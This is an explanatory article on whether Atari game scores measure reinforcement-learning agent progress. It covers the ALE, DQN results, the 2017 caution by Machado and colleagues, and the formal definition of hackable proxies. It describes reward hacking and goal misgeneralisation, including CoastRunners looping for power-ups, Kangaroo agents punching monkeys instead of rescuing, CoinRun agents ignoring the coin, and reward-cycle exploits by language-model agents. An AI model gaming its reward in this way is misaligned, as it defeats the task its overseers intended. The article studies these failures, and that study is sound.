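# Score as a measure of agent progress in Atari-style games

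## Atari games as a test of general agents, and what the score counts

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is a software platform that turns games for the Atari 2600, a home video game console from 1977, into test problems for artificial intelligence. A program, called an agent, receives the screen image, sends back joystick movements and collects points. Researchers use the platform mainly for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. They usually judge an agent by the points it collects in one playthrough. In 2017, some of the people who had built the platform cautioned that this number can mislead, because in some games an agent can score many points while ignoring what players see as the game's purpose.

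### Why Atari games

Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) introduced the platform in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, which appeared in a journal in 2013, the year that later papers cite. They wanted to measure general competence, the ability of one algorithm to do well at many different tasks without an expert reworking it for each. A handful of test problems cannot show this, because researchers adjust their methods until they work on those problems, and the adjustment can account for much of the success. Bellemare and colleagues therefore asked for tasks that were varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to resemble problems an agent might meet in practice, and created by someone other than the experimenter.

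Atari games were well suited to testing general agents. Companies had released over 500, including shooters, puzzles, sports games and action-adventures. The console had only 128 bytes of working memory, and cartridges typically held two to four kilobytes. This simplicity kept the games within reach of the algorithms of the day and let a modern computer run them at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times their normal speed. Yet people had found the games challenging enough to buy. Even Pong, a table-tennis game, was richer on the Atari than in the versions researchers had written. A game could last 10,000 time steps, compared with 200 to 1,000 in other test problems of the period, and fully predicting the paddle's position required knowing the player's last 18 actions.

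Competitions in reinforcement learning and planning already existed, but the research community supplied most of their tasks, and Bellemare and colleagues observed that such tasks tend to reflect what the community is already working on. Atari games were designed independently of that community, by people with no algorithm to promote. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, still counts this independence among the platform's chief merits, and adds that tasks made without reinforcement learning in mind help to avoid faulty reward functions, which an agent can satisfy without doing the intended task.

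Game designers awarded points to entertain players, so they had no reason to make the score a good measure of an algorithm's skill. A designer with no stake in the experiment won't rig the points in favour of an algorithm, but that doesn't seem to me enough reason to trust the score as a measure of skill.

Bellemare and colleagues adjusted their methods on five games and then tested them on 50 others, which they drew at random from 123 suitable titles. This split guards against algorithms that suit only the games their makers had in view. It doesn't help if points are a poor measure, because points decide the results in both sets of games.

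### One step of the interface

The ALE is built on Stella, an open-source program that emulates the console's hardware. At each step, the ALE gives the agent an observation, by default the current screen, which is 160 pixels wide and 210 high. The agent then chooses one of 18 actions. The joystick has three positions on each of two axes and a button that is either pressed or not, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations, including doing nothing. The ALE passes the action to Stella, which advances the game. The ALE then reads the player's current score and whether the game is over. The agent receives the new screen, a reward and, if the game is over, a signal that play has ended.

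The reward is typically the change in the point counter, so if an action raises the counter from 20 to 24, the reward is 4. The platform's programmers define the reward separately for each game, and in some games it can be negative. In Pong, for example, the opponent's points count against the agent.

The games run at 60 frames a second, but agents seldom choose a new action on every frame. Agents in the first benchmark acted on every fifth frame, or 12 times a second, and most later work uses every fourth. Many games ignore some of the 18 actions, and the software leaves these out unless the user asks for the full set, according to *Environments*, a page of the Farama Foundation's current documentation for the platform. Researchers also commonly give the agent the last four screens together, because a single screen does not show which way a ball is moving.

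Nothing in this exchange tells the agent what the game is about. The printed manuals usually explain how points are earned, and the Farama Foundation refers human readers to them, but the agent gets only the points themselves. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes its agent as learning from the video, the reward, the end-of-game signal and the list of possible actions, "just as a human player would". This comparison leaves out what a human player already knows. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), an announcement of the same team's later results, points out that a person new to Breakout, a game of knocking bricks out of a wall with a ball and a paddle, already knows how a ball bounces. A person also has some idea, from the picture and from other games, of what to do with a wall of bricks, while the agent has to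 learn both things from the points.

### Reward, return and score

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Formally, it assigns a probability to each action in each situation, and the agent learns by changing its policy to earn more reward. An *episode* is one playthrough. It begins when the platform resets the game and ends at game over, which often means the player has lost the last life, or at a time limit if the experimenter set one.

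Some games need that limit. In Tennis, an agent can keep an episode going forever by never serving, which is the reason Bellemare and colleagues gave for including the option. Similarly, the screen in Breakout stays frozen until the player presses the button.

Write $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$ and $T$ for the last step of the episode. The *score* is the plain sum of the rewards:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

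When each reward is the change in the point counter, $r_t = c_t - c_{t-1}$, the rewards sum to $c_T - c_0$, the final reading of the counter minus the first. For a game that starts at zero, the score is therefore the number on the screen when play stops. This number is easy to understand and check, but it doesn't show how the agent earned its points. An agent could get the same thousand points by repeating one trick a hundred times or by playing through ten levels.

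The quantity that agents learn to maximise is usually a different one. The *discounted return* from step $t$ onwards is

$$R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

where $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$ once more. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point that lies 100 steps ahead counts for about 0.37 of a point now. If $\gamma$ is 1, the return from the first step is simply the score.

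Researchers commonly train an agent to maximise the discounted sum of rewards but judge it on the undiscounted sum. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues explained the practice in a footnote to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) and kept the footnote in the journal version (2018). Their main reason was that experience had shown that agents generally perform better on the undiscounted sum when they maximise the discounted one. They added that discounting gives the agent a reason to score sooner.

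Castro is less comfortable with training on one discount factor and testing on another. Which policy is best depends on $\gamma$, so the same algorithm run with two discount factors aims at two different policies, and the theory does not determine which is better. The undiscounted score allows both to be compared on the same measure, but it is not the objective that most agents are trained on. Castro therefore asks researchers to state the discount factors used in training and in the test (normally 1 for the ALE). His request seems right, though stating that the test uses $\gamma = 1$ only clarifies how the points were added up, not what they were awarded for.

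Even in the first benchmark results, a higher score did not always mean better play. Bellemare and colleagues tested several learning agents on 55 games, including the five they had used for tuning, and compared them with crude baselines such as playing randomly or repeating one action. In 40 of the games, a learning agent beat the baselines. But in Tennis, Double Dunk (a basketball game) and Journey Escape, the best policy was to do nothing. An agent that tries to play Tennis but plays badly loses points, so it scores lower than one that stands still and stays at zero.

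They also tried agents that search ahead, using the emulator to test where each sequence of actions would lead. These beat both the learners and the baselines in 49 of the 55 games. In four of the six exceptions (Freeway, Private Eye, Montezuma's Revenge and Venture), points are rare and take long planning to reach. Until the first points arrive, an agent that has almost reached them has the same score as one that has wandered at random.

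### The result that made the benchmark famous

The ALE became widely known through DeepMind's Deep Q-Network (DQN). DQN uses a neural network that takes in the last four screens, shrunk and converted to greyscale, and estimates, for each possible action, the discounted return that will follow if the agent takes that action and plays as well as it can afterwards. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. It also stores its past experiences and learns from random samples of them, each time moving an estimate towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. During training it uses only whether a reward is positive, negative or zero, which lets the same settings work in games with very different point scales.

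Mnih and colleagues first tried it on seven games in 2013. The figures below are average points per episode, except the human expert's, which are medians after about two hours of play on each game.

| Game | Random play | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
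| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |

The games use different scoring units, so later work rescales the scores before averaging them. DQN beat the expert at Breakout, Enduro and Pong but fell far short at Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, where, according to the paper, the network has to find a strategy that extends over long time scales.

Two years later, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) presented the version of DQN that drew general attention. It played 49 games with the same design and settings. It outscored the best earlier learning methods on 43 of them, and on 29 it reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score, counting random play as zero. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall and send the ball through to destroy bricks from behind.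 It still could not play Montezuma's Revenge well, an adventure game that requires long planning.

Although the design was the same for each game, a network that had learned one game could not play another well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes in its account of these experiments. The learning procedure did generalise, and the evidence for this was the list of scores across games.

The 2015 work also set a standard experiment length of 200 million training frames, or about 38 days of play at 60 frames a second. (Castro's paper has 38 hours, evidently a slip.) Agents have since improved so much that many researchers regard the benchmark as saturated, with little room left to show gains. Castro reports this view but thinks the games are still useful for studying how and why learning algorithms behave as they do, and he wants less emphasis on achieving the highest score.

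### The warning of 2017

By 2017 hundreds of papers had used the ALE, but in ways that made their results hard to compare. Machado and colleagues wrote a paper to address this. Three of its six authors, Marc Bellemare, Joel Veness and Michael Bowling, had also written the article that introduced the ALE, so the paper's criticism of the platform's main measure came partly from insiders.

In the background section, directly after defining the score, they called it a quite natural measure but cautioned that a score alone is "not necessarily an indicator of AI progress". They explained that agents can maximise their score in some games by "getting stuck" in a loop of "small" rewards, without pursuing what people who play the game would see as its main purpose. They said they would still focus on score because it was the most common measure of performance. The 2018 journal version repeats the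 passage word for word.

The passage names no game and cites no experiment. Its qualifiers, "not necessarily" and "in some games", allow for the score being a good guide most of the time. In Breakout, for example, DQN's tunnel both earned more points and was better play. The passage is less precise about how the problem arises. If an agent *maximises* its score by going round in a loop, no agent could score higher, and the problem is how the game awards points. If the agent is *stuck* in the loop, it could probably have scored more elsewhere, and the problem is that it failed to learn how. A better algorithm would fix the second problem but might make the first one worse.

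The paper also didn't offer a replacement. It kept the score because everyone else used it, which is a fair reason in a paper about making results comparable but doesn't show that the score measures progress. Its recommendations on scoring concern how to obtain and report scores: when to end an episode, how to count training time, and how to stop an agent from succeeding by memorising a fixed sequence of moves. A laboratory could follow them all and still publish a record score from an agent going round in circles, so they don't establish when a higher score means better play.

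## The game's intended goal and why its score may differ from it

Whether a higher score means better play depends on what the player is trying to do. A game's *intended goal* is what the player is supposed to do, according to its designers, its manual or its players. There is little room for disagreement about Pong, because winning points is the whole game. But people can disagree about the goal of Kangaroo, a 1983 game about a mother kangaroo whose baby is held by monkeys, and an agent that looks excellent by one account of the goal may look useless by another.

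### Who decides what a game is for

In their warning, Machado and colleagues refer to what people "would consider to be the game's main goal", which makes the goal a matter of human opinion. A survey of players could in principle settle what that goal is, but they didn't cite one.

Players don't all have the same goal. TASVideos' *Kangaroo* page presents a recording whose two makers used emulator tools and aimed only to beat the game as fast as possible. They improved on the previous recording by 0.02 seconds, and stopping to collect points would have slowed them down.

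Asking the designer is no simpler, because it isn't obvious who designed Kangaroo. According to *Kangaroo*, a page on the enthusiasts' site AtariProtos, Sun Corporation created the game for arcades, Atari licensed it, and two programmers at another company, GCC, wrote the Atari 2600 version. Anyone who wants to know what they intended will mostly have to infer it from the game and what Atari printed about it.

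The remaining sources for the goal are the manual and the experimenter. An experimenter has an algorithm to promote and might choose the goal after seeing what the agent can do. The manual has the advantage that someone without that interest wrote it before the experiment. For judging agents, it seems reasonable to accept a goal only if someone other than the experimenter wrote it down beforehand and an observer can tell from a recording whether the agent reached it.

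### Games about points and games with a task

The platform's documentation briefly describes each game, and *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023), a paper on extracting objects from the games' screens, reprints more than 40 of these descriptions. In Video Pinball, the player tries to keep the ball in play and get the highest score. In Asteroids, the player shoots asteroids to break them up, and clearing the screen brings a new level with more of them. Neither description mentions anything to finish. An agent that scores higher at Video Pinball is better at the game.

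Other games do have a task. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to find the emperor's treasure in a maze of chambers. In Pitfall, the player has 20 minutes to collect all the treasures in a jungle, and in Private Eye, the player has to solve five cases, each before a deadline. An observer can tell without looking at the score whether the player has completed these tasks.

Score can still be a good measure of progress when a game has an intended task. In Freeway, the player guides chickens across a busy road and gets one point for each chicken that reaches the other side, so the score equals the number of completed crossings. A score that matches the task less exactly can also be a good enough measure. If nearly all the points in a treasure hunt game come from treasures, a high score means the player collected many of them.

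Kangaroo is harder to classify because descriptions of its goal differ on whether points matter. On the Farama Foundation's *Kangaroo* page, the player's aim is to "score as many points as you can" while helping the mother rescue her baby. She climbs ladders, picks bonus fruit and punches monkeys on the way. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) quotes a game site that describes the game without mentioning points. In that description, the mother starts on the bottom floor and tries to reach the top floor, where the monkeys hold her joey.

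The Farama Foundation's sentence can be read in two ways. The rescue could be a condition, so the best player is the one who earns the most points among those who save the baby. Or it could be the story that accompanies the point-collecting, so the best player is whoever earns the most points, whether or not they save the baby. An agent that spends the whole game on the bottom floor punching monkeys fails under the first reading but might be ideal under the second.

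Atari's advertising text for the 2600 cartridge, available on MobyGames, a database of video games, mentions both "ducking and leaping and punching for points" and a precious baby who needs help, so it doesn't settle the matter either. Still, the rescue is difficult to dismiss as incidental because it appears in all of these descriptions, as well as in those on TASVideos and AtariProtos, while points appear only in the Farama Foundation's and Atari's. The descriptions that omit points come from game sites rather than from Atari, so they're weak evidence that points were unimportant.

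### The argument against ranking by score

The 2017 warning is only a few sentences long, but it contains an argument:

1. The game has a goal besides points.
2. Some policy scores higher than another and serves that goal worse.
3. So ranking agents by score can put them in the wrong order.

The conclusion follows, provided that "wrong" means wrong with respect to that goal. Whether the premises are true varies from game to game.

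On the descriptions above, Video Pinball and Asteroids have no goal besides points, so the argument that score differs from the goal doesn't apply to them. It has little force in Freeway, where the goal and the points coincide. Montezuma's Revenge clearly has a separate goal. Kangaroo has one if the rescue is a condition, but not if the rescue is only a story. A conclusion about the benchmark as a whole would require going through the games and counting those with a separate goal.

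Hypothetical examples of a policy that scores higher than another but serves the game's goal worse are easy to construct. In Kangaroo, one player might collect every piece of fruit and fall from the last ladder, while another climbs straight to the baby and collects nothing. The first player scores higher if fruit is worth enough points. But a researcher comparing agents needs to know whether this happens with the policies that training actually produces, and the evidence from Kangaroo on that question is mixed.

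Delfosse and colleagues state that punching monkeys earns more in total than climbing up to save the baby, but in one of their comparisons, the agents that pursued the goal scored higher. Agents that they steered towards the baby with an extra reward completed the level and averaged 4,050 of the game's own points. Agents of the same design without the extra reward stayed below, punching monkeys, and averaged 2,777.

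The comparison doesn't isolate what a rescue is worth, because the steered agents also had fewer inputs and fewer actions to choose from. The highest Kangaroo average in the same results, 13,297, isn't comparable with the other two because it came from conventional neural networks on an older version of the environment with different settings. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that score and rescue diverge in practice just because someone can describe a policy under which they would.

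### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea of a misleading measure an exact form. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. Here the proxy is the score and the thing one cares about is the intended goal, which has to take the form of a reward too, such as 1 for saving the baby and 0 otherwise. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average according to the proxy, and $J_2(\pi)$ for the total according to the true reward. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

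$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In words, the proxy and the true reward rank two policies in opposite orders. If no such two policies exist, the pair is *unhackable*.

An invented game, loosely modelled on Kangaroo, has only two policies. *Box* stays on the bottom floor and earns 500 points, while *Rescue* climbs to the baby and earns 200. The score is hackable because it ranks the two policies in the opposite order to the goal. If the designer raises the reward for a rescue to 1,000 points, Rescue is better by both measures. The score is then unhackable, because there is no other pair of policies to compare. It would also be unhackable if both policies earned exactly 500 points, because a tie doesn't count as an opposite ranking.

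Even a large bonus for finishing does not always fix the problem when agents can be only partly competent. For example, we can keep the 1,000-point rescue and add *Idle*, which does nothing, and a clumsy rescuer, which saves the baby in 40% of games and scores no points in the rest.

| Policy | Average score | Chance of saving the baby |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 1,000 | 100% |
| Box | 500 | 0% |
| Clumsy rescuer | 400 | 40% |
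| Idle | 0 | 0% |

Comparing only Rescue, Box and Idle shows no reversal. Adding the clumsy rescuer creates one, because it scores less than Box but saves the baby in two games out of five, while Box never saves it. So the score can misrank agents even in a game where the policy that finishes the task earns the best possible score.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is the normal situation. Their theorem concerns the set of all stochastic policies, which are policies that may choose their actions by chance, with any probabilities. Over that set, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only in two uninteresting cases. Either one of them gives every policy the same value, or the two put all policies in exactly the same order. (The paper's abstract mentions only the case of a constant reward, but the main text allows for both.)

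The proof is short if a policy can also remember what it did earlier. Suppose neither reward is constant and the pair is unhackable, so the two rewards share a best policy and a worst one. Let $\pi_\lambda$ be the policy that tosses a weighted coin at the start of the game and plays the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst otherwise. Both rewards rise linearly as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, so any other policy $\pi$ matches one mixture, $\pi_\alpha$, on the proxy and one, $\pi_\beta$, on the true reward. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, a mixture halfway between them scores higher than $\pi$ on one reward and lower on the other, which contradicts unhackability. So $\alpha = \beta$ for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

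In the invented game, Rescue is the best policy and Idle the worst. Box matches the mixture of the two with $\alpha = 0.5$ on score and the one with $\beta = 0$ on the goal. Score and the goal therefore rank Box and any mixture between 0 and 0.5 in opposite orders. The clumsy rescuer is one such case, because it has the same averages as the mixture at 0.4.

Policies without memory need a different proof because they can't choose at random once and then stick to that choice. In a hallway, a mixture of "always go left" and "always go right" keeps to one direction, while a memoryless policy that goes left half the time often turns back. Skalse and colleagues used the fact that the average total reward is a weighted sum. For each situation and action, it multiplies the reward by how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits counting for less if there is discounting. Two weighted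 sums of the same quantities rise and fall together under every small change in behaviour only if they are, in effect, the same sum on a different scale. Otherwise, some change raises one and lowers the other. The result holds even when only policies that already do well on the proxy are considered.

The theorem is a limited objection to using the score, because it guarantees that a reversal exists but not that it is large or that any sensible training method would find it. Real agents also have fewer policies available than the theorem assumes, since a network that receives only the last few screens can't distinguish every situation. The theorem also applies to any substitute for the score that doesn't rank policies exactly as the goal does. For example, counting completed levels would be hackable too if the goal were to complete them quickly.

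Hacking is also easier to avoid when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues showed that such a set always allows at least one unhackable pair outside the uninteresting cases. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values all three equally. Rewarding it for only the attic and the bedroom is safe if it cleans each room completely or not at all. Rewarding it for the attic alone is not safe, because it would then prefer a clean attic to a clean bedroom and kitchen. Roughly, leaving things out is harmless if everything left out matters no more in total than any single thing kept in. A leaderboard of ten agents is also a finite set, so the score may well rank those ten correctly, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would rank an eleventh correctly.

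### The case for treating points as the goal

Defenders of the score reasonably object that points are the game's own rule. The game's makers fixed how to award them decades ago, so every laboratory uses the same rule and nobody has to interpret a manual. Using points therefore avoids what Machado and colleagues call "experimenter's bias". Researchers who set their own goals could choose ones at which their agents happen to do well, and a suite of 60 games gives them plenty of opportunities. Setting separate goals also requires knowledge about each game, which Machado and colleagues wanted to minimize. They advised against ending an episode when the agent loses a life partly for that reason.

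In Kangaroo, Delfosse and colleagues gave the agent an extra reward for moving left on some floors, right on others, and upwards, so the reward more or less contained the route. In Skiing, where the player should pass between pairs of flags as fast as possible, they first rewarded the agent according to its distance from the flags. The agent learned to stop between them, so they added a reward for speed. They showed, as they intended, that people can correct such agents. The danger is that rewards like these rely heavily on the experimenter's guidance, which the benchmark was meant to do without.

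One reply is that researchers can judge an agent by a goal without training it on that goal. They can train it on points alone, then check a recording to see whether the kangaroo reached her baby. The check teaches the agent nothing about the route, and if the goal comes from a description written before the experiment, the researchers haven't chosen it to suit the agent. The drawback is that the agent is tested on a goal it was never given. If it fails, it is fair to conclude that the points didn't teach it the task, but not that it is bad at learning.

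The score also probably depends more on experimenters' choices than the objection assumes. Skiing is a race against the clock, with a five-second penalty for each missed gate, so someone had to turn time into a reward before an agent could learn from it. The platform's programmers made such decisions once for everybody, which does protect against favouritism, but a published list of goals would offer the same protection.

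Players don't have to aim for the highest score just because a game counts points. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the game Frostbite. The player hops across an Arctic river on blocks of ice, and the hops that turn the blocks from white to blue add pieces to an igloo. A person who knows the game can take up a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, without relearning the game. A network like DQN has learned to estimate future points, so its makers would have to change the rewards and retrain it for the new goal. Delfosse and colleagues describe the resulting "Frostbite challenge" as a test of whether agents can form sub-goals of several steps, such as collecting certain objects while avoiding others.

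Frostbite only partly supports critics of the score. It shows that a game's rules don't determine the player's aim, so the fact that points are part of the rules doesn't establish that they are the goal. But the rules also allow a player to aim for the lowest score, which nobody thinks is the purpose of Frostbite. If any aim a player can adopt is legitimate, the rescue in Kangaroo is no more the game's goal than points are.

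The objection therefore seems right about goals that experimenters invent for their own agents, and right that an agent trained on points has done nothing wrong by collecting them. But it doesn't show that an agent with more points is closer to saving the baby. Researchers can report a Kangaroo score as a score, but they need other evidence to call it progress at the game.

### A wrong measure and a wrong cue

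An agent can also miss the goal when the reward measures it correctly, which Delfosse and colleagues treat as a separate failure from a faulty reward. They call the reward in Kangaroo ill-defined, meaning that an agent that maximises it will do something other than what people wanted. A well-known case of the same fault is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

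*Goal misalignment*, in their terms, is when an agent pursues a side-goal that coincides with the real goal during training but later diverges from it. Their example from earlier research is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agents ignored it and still headed for the end of the level. The reward was sound, but the agents had learned to rely on a cue that happened to coincide with the coin, much as some Pong agents follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

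The two faults call for different checks. An agent that follows the wrong cue loses reward when the game is altered so that the cue no longer leads to the goal, so the fault shows up in the ordinary score. More varied training might then fix it without a change to the reward. Altering the game is much less useful when the score is the wrong measure of the goal. A kangaroo that punches monkeys for points can keep doing so in a redesigned level and still score highly. To find that fault, someone has to watch the agent play or record something other than points.

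## When repeating small rewards pays more than finishing the game

A *score loop* is a repeatable sequence of play that keeps earning points without advancing the game. If no policy scores higher than one that uses the loop, score is a poor measure of progress in that game. If the agent could have scored more by moving on, the problem is in how it learned. Deciding between these explanations requires working out what other policies would have scored, which a recording of the agent repeating the loop doesn't show.

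### What the loop is worth in points

Suppose a game has a loop that earns the player 100 points every 120 frames, or two seconds. Finishing the level takes 3,600 frames, or one minute, and gives 4,000 points, all at the end. The player can leave the loop and start the level at any time. An episode lasts 18,000 frames, or five minutes.

The value of looping depends on what happens after the level.

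| Policy | Score if finishing ends the game | Score if an equal level always follows |
|---|---|---|
| Loop throughout | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Finish as fast as possible | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Loop for 14,400 frames, then finish | 16,000 | 16,000 |

If finishing ends the game, a player who finishes at once gives up four more minutes of scoring and gets the lowest score of the three. The highest-scoring policy loops for four minutes and finishes in the last minute. The measure is flawed here, even though that policy does eventually finish.

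To put this generally, let the loop pay $a$ points every $n$ frames, let finishing pay $B$ points after $m$ frames, and let the episode last $T$ frames. Looping throughout beats finishing at once when

$$\frac{aT}{n} > B,$$

which in the example means any episode longer than 4,800 frames, or 80 seconds. Finishing in the last minute is worth the trouble when $B > am/n$, the points that the loop would earn in the same time. That comes to 3,000 points here, so with a smaller bonus the best policy would never finish at all.

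A larger bonus for finishing doesn't get rid of the loop. If finishing earned a million points, the best policy would still loop for four minutes first and score 1,012,000. The larger bonus would at least give a player who finishes immediately a far higher score than one who only loops.

The 16,000-point policy also requires the agent to track time. An agent that receives only the last four screens can't count 14,400 frames unless the game displays the time. It could leave the loop with some fixed chance after each round, but it would often leave much too early or too late. Looping forever is its best available policy because it earns 15,000 points, which is more than the agent would average with any fixed chance of leaving.

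*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a similar problem in an earlier experiment on Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. Completing the level ended the game, but the agent could reach the top rung repeatedly, and it stayed there indefinitely. The researchers had trained it on a learned estimate of reward instead of the game's points, so this was not a score loop, but the repeated rewards could similarly add up to more than the reward for finishing.

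If finishing a level always leads to an equivalent one, the player gives up no future points by finishing, so only the scoring rates matter. Looping earns 0.83 points per frame and finishing earns 1.11. An agent that loops throughout scores 5,000 points less than it could have, and this shortfall is due to the learning algorithm.

That conclusion assumes an agent that can finish reliably. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and a failed attempt takes a minute but has no other penalty. Trying to finish then earns $20{,}000p$ points on average, which beats the loop only if $p$ is above 0.75. An agent that succeeds in 60% of its attempts averages 12,000 points, so at its present level of skill it scores more by looping. Practice at the level would eventually earn more points, but the immediate advantage of looping makes it hard for the agent to learn its way out of the loop.

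### How discounting favours the loop

Most agents learn to maximise the discounted return, which counts later rewards for less. Say the agent makes one decision every four frames. The loop then pays every 30 decisions and finishing pays every 900. If a stream pays $x$ points every $d$ decisions without end, and each decision before a payment multiplies it by $\gamma$, its value is

$$V = x\gamma^{d} + x\gamma^{2d} + \dots = \frac{x\,\gamma^{d}}{1-\gamma^{d}}.$$

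| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Value of looping | Value of finishing level after level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 284 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 3,282 | 2,738 |
| 0.9995 | 6,615 | 7,036 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, the 4,000 points are so far away that they are worth less than one point now. Finishing becomes worth more than looping only at a discount factor of about 0.9994. Below that, an agent that perfectly maximized its training objective would still loop, even though finishing scores 5,000 points more. If we judge the learner by whether a higher score was available, it is at fault, but a better learning algorithm wouldn't help unless it also changed the discount factor.

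Treating the streams as endless doesn't affect the comparison, because stopping both after 18,000 frames shrinks their values by the same proportion. The threshold of 0.9994 also applies when finishing ends the game and the agent has a clock. With a minute left, an agent trained at 0.99 would stay in the loop and score 15,000 rather than 16,000.

As a common rule of thumb, an agent with discount factor $\gamma$ looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ decisions ahead. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, that is 100 decisions, or less than seven seconds of play at four frames per decision. The same discount factor covers less time if the agent applies it more often. *Physical Atari* (2026), a platform for real-time learning on robots, uses a discount factor of 0.99 per frame, so the rule gives less than two seconds. Its experiments also set a limit of 18,000 frames without reward. This limit can cut short an episode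 in which the agent stops earning rewards, but an agent in a score loop would never reach it.

*On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) tested the obvious remedy, training on the undiscounted score, on 57 Atari games, and the agent performed very poorly overall. It did well in a few games, and at Bowling it outscored some of the strongest agents of the time. Part of the difficulty also appeared in a small test problem, a row of nine positions with the largest reward at one end. A simple agent learned best there with discount factors between 0.5 and 0.9, and did worse with higher ones. A likely reason is that a long horizon makes the agent add up many more uncertain future rewards, so its estimates are noisier.

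Hessel and colleagues also let the agent adjust its own discount factor during training, using the undiscounted return as the guide. This worked slightly better than a fixed, tuned value. The resulting horizons differed widely between games. They grew to almost 1,000 steps or more in Robotank, Bank Heist and Tutankham, but shrank in Surround and Double Dunk. A single discount factor is therefore unlikely to suit the whole benchmark, and will probably make the agent too short-sighted in some games.

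### How reward clipping favours the loop

*Reward clipping* is DQN's practice of training on only the sign of each reward, which is 1, 0 or −1. In the invented game, 100 points and 4,000 points both become 1. Looping throughout then earns 150, thirty times the 5 earned by finishing five levels, so the agent prefers the loop even without discounting. Clipping also changes the best policy when finishing ends the game, because looping for 14,400 frames and then finishing earns 120 + 1 = 121, less than the 150 from never finishing.

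Mnih and colleagues acknowledged in 2013 that clipping rewards could affect the agent's performance, because the agent can't tell large rewards from small ones. Clipping still works well in many games. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) attributes this to the games' design, which happens to suit an agent that collects many rewards regardless of their size.

If the level in the invented game gave its 4,000 points in 40 instalments of 100, one every 90 frames, instead of all at the end, finishing five levels would bring 200 clipped rewards against the loop's 150. Finishing levels would also be better at every discount factor, since rewards of the same size would come more often. Clipping and discounting favour frequent, early rewards, whether they come from a loop or from steady progress through a level. They are most likely to favour the wrong behaviour in games that save the points for the end.

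Clipping can also hide differences between penalties. In Space Fortress, a shooting game that researchers use to study learning, losing the ship costs 100 points and firing a missile costs 2. *Learning Time-Sensitive Strategies in Space Fortress* (2018) reports that clipping turned both penalties into −1, so the agent could not tell them apart. After the researchers cut the penalty for a shot to 0.05, the agent could learn that losing the ship was worse.

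Clipping can even reward a loop that gains no points. Suppose a game takes away 100 points and lets the player win them back ten at a time. The score ends where it started, but the clipped rewards add up to −1 + 10 = 9. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a similar calculation for language-model agents, whose reward depended on how many linked conditions of a task they had met. With each reward capped at 0.3 in either direction, breaking a condition and repairing it earned 0.3, although it left the task where it had started. The agents didn't exploit this in training, though. Such cycles occurred in 1.2–1.5% of the recorded runs, and on average the cap removed more reward than it added.

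### Why the agent finds the loop first

An agent can compare two options only after it has found both, and a loop of small rewards is usually easier to find. Suppose that entering the loop takes three particular choices in a row from the 18 possible actions, while finishing the level takes ten. Random play would enter the loop once in 5,832 attempts on average, and finish the level once in about 3.6 trillion. In real games, an agent can make many wrong moves and still succeed, so the true odds are better, but it still finds the short sequence much sooner.

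DQN explores by sometimes acting at random. Mnih and colleagues started with entirely random actions, reduced their share to 10% over the first million frames and kept it there. Early on, such an agent finds the loop by chance and learns that it earns points. Later random actions occasionally move it a step or two away, but it has never seen a reward anywhere else, so it follows its estimates back to the loop. At 10%, the chance that any given decision begins a run of ten random actions is about one in ten billion.

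Finishing the level once by luck might not change the agent's behaviour either. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent would learn that finishing is worth half a point from the start of the level, compared with 284 points for the loop. If it also clips rewards, finishing counts for no more than a single round of the loop. Better exploration can therefore get the agent out of the loop only if its training objective already favours finishing.

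In *Deceptive Games* (2018), Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues designed small games whose rewards lead away from the best policy, and tested existing agents from a video-game AI competition on them. Every agent fell for several kinds of deception, though different agents had different weaknesses. *Superstition in the Network* (2019) examines the same question for deep reinforcement learning, and includes a game in which an action that gives an early reward discourages further exploration. Because the researchers built these games to mislead agents, the results don't show how often Atari games do so, although Anderson and colleagues think many existing games are deceptive to some extent.

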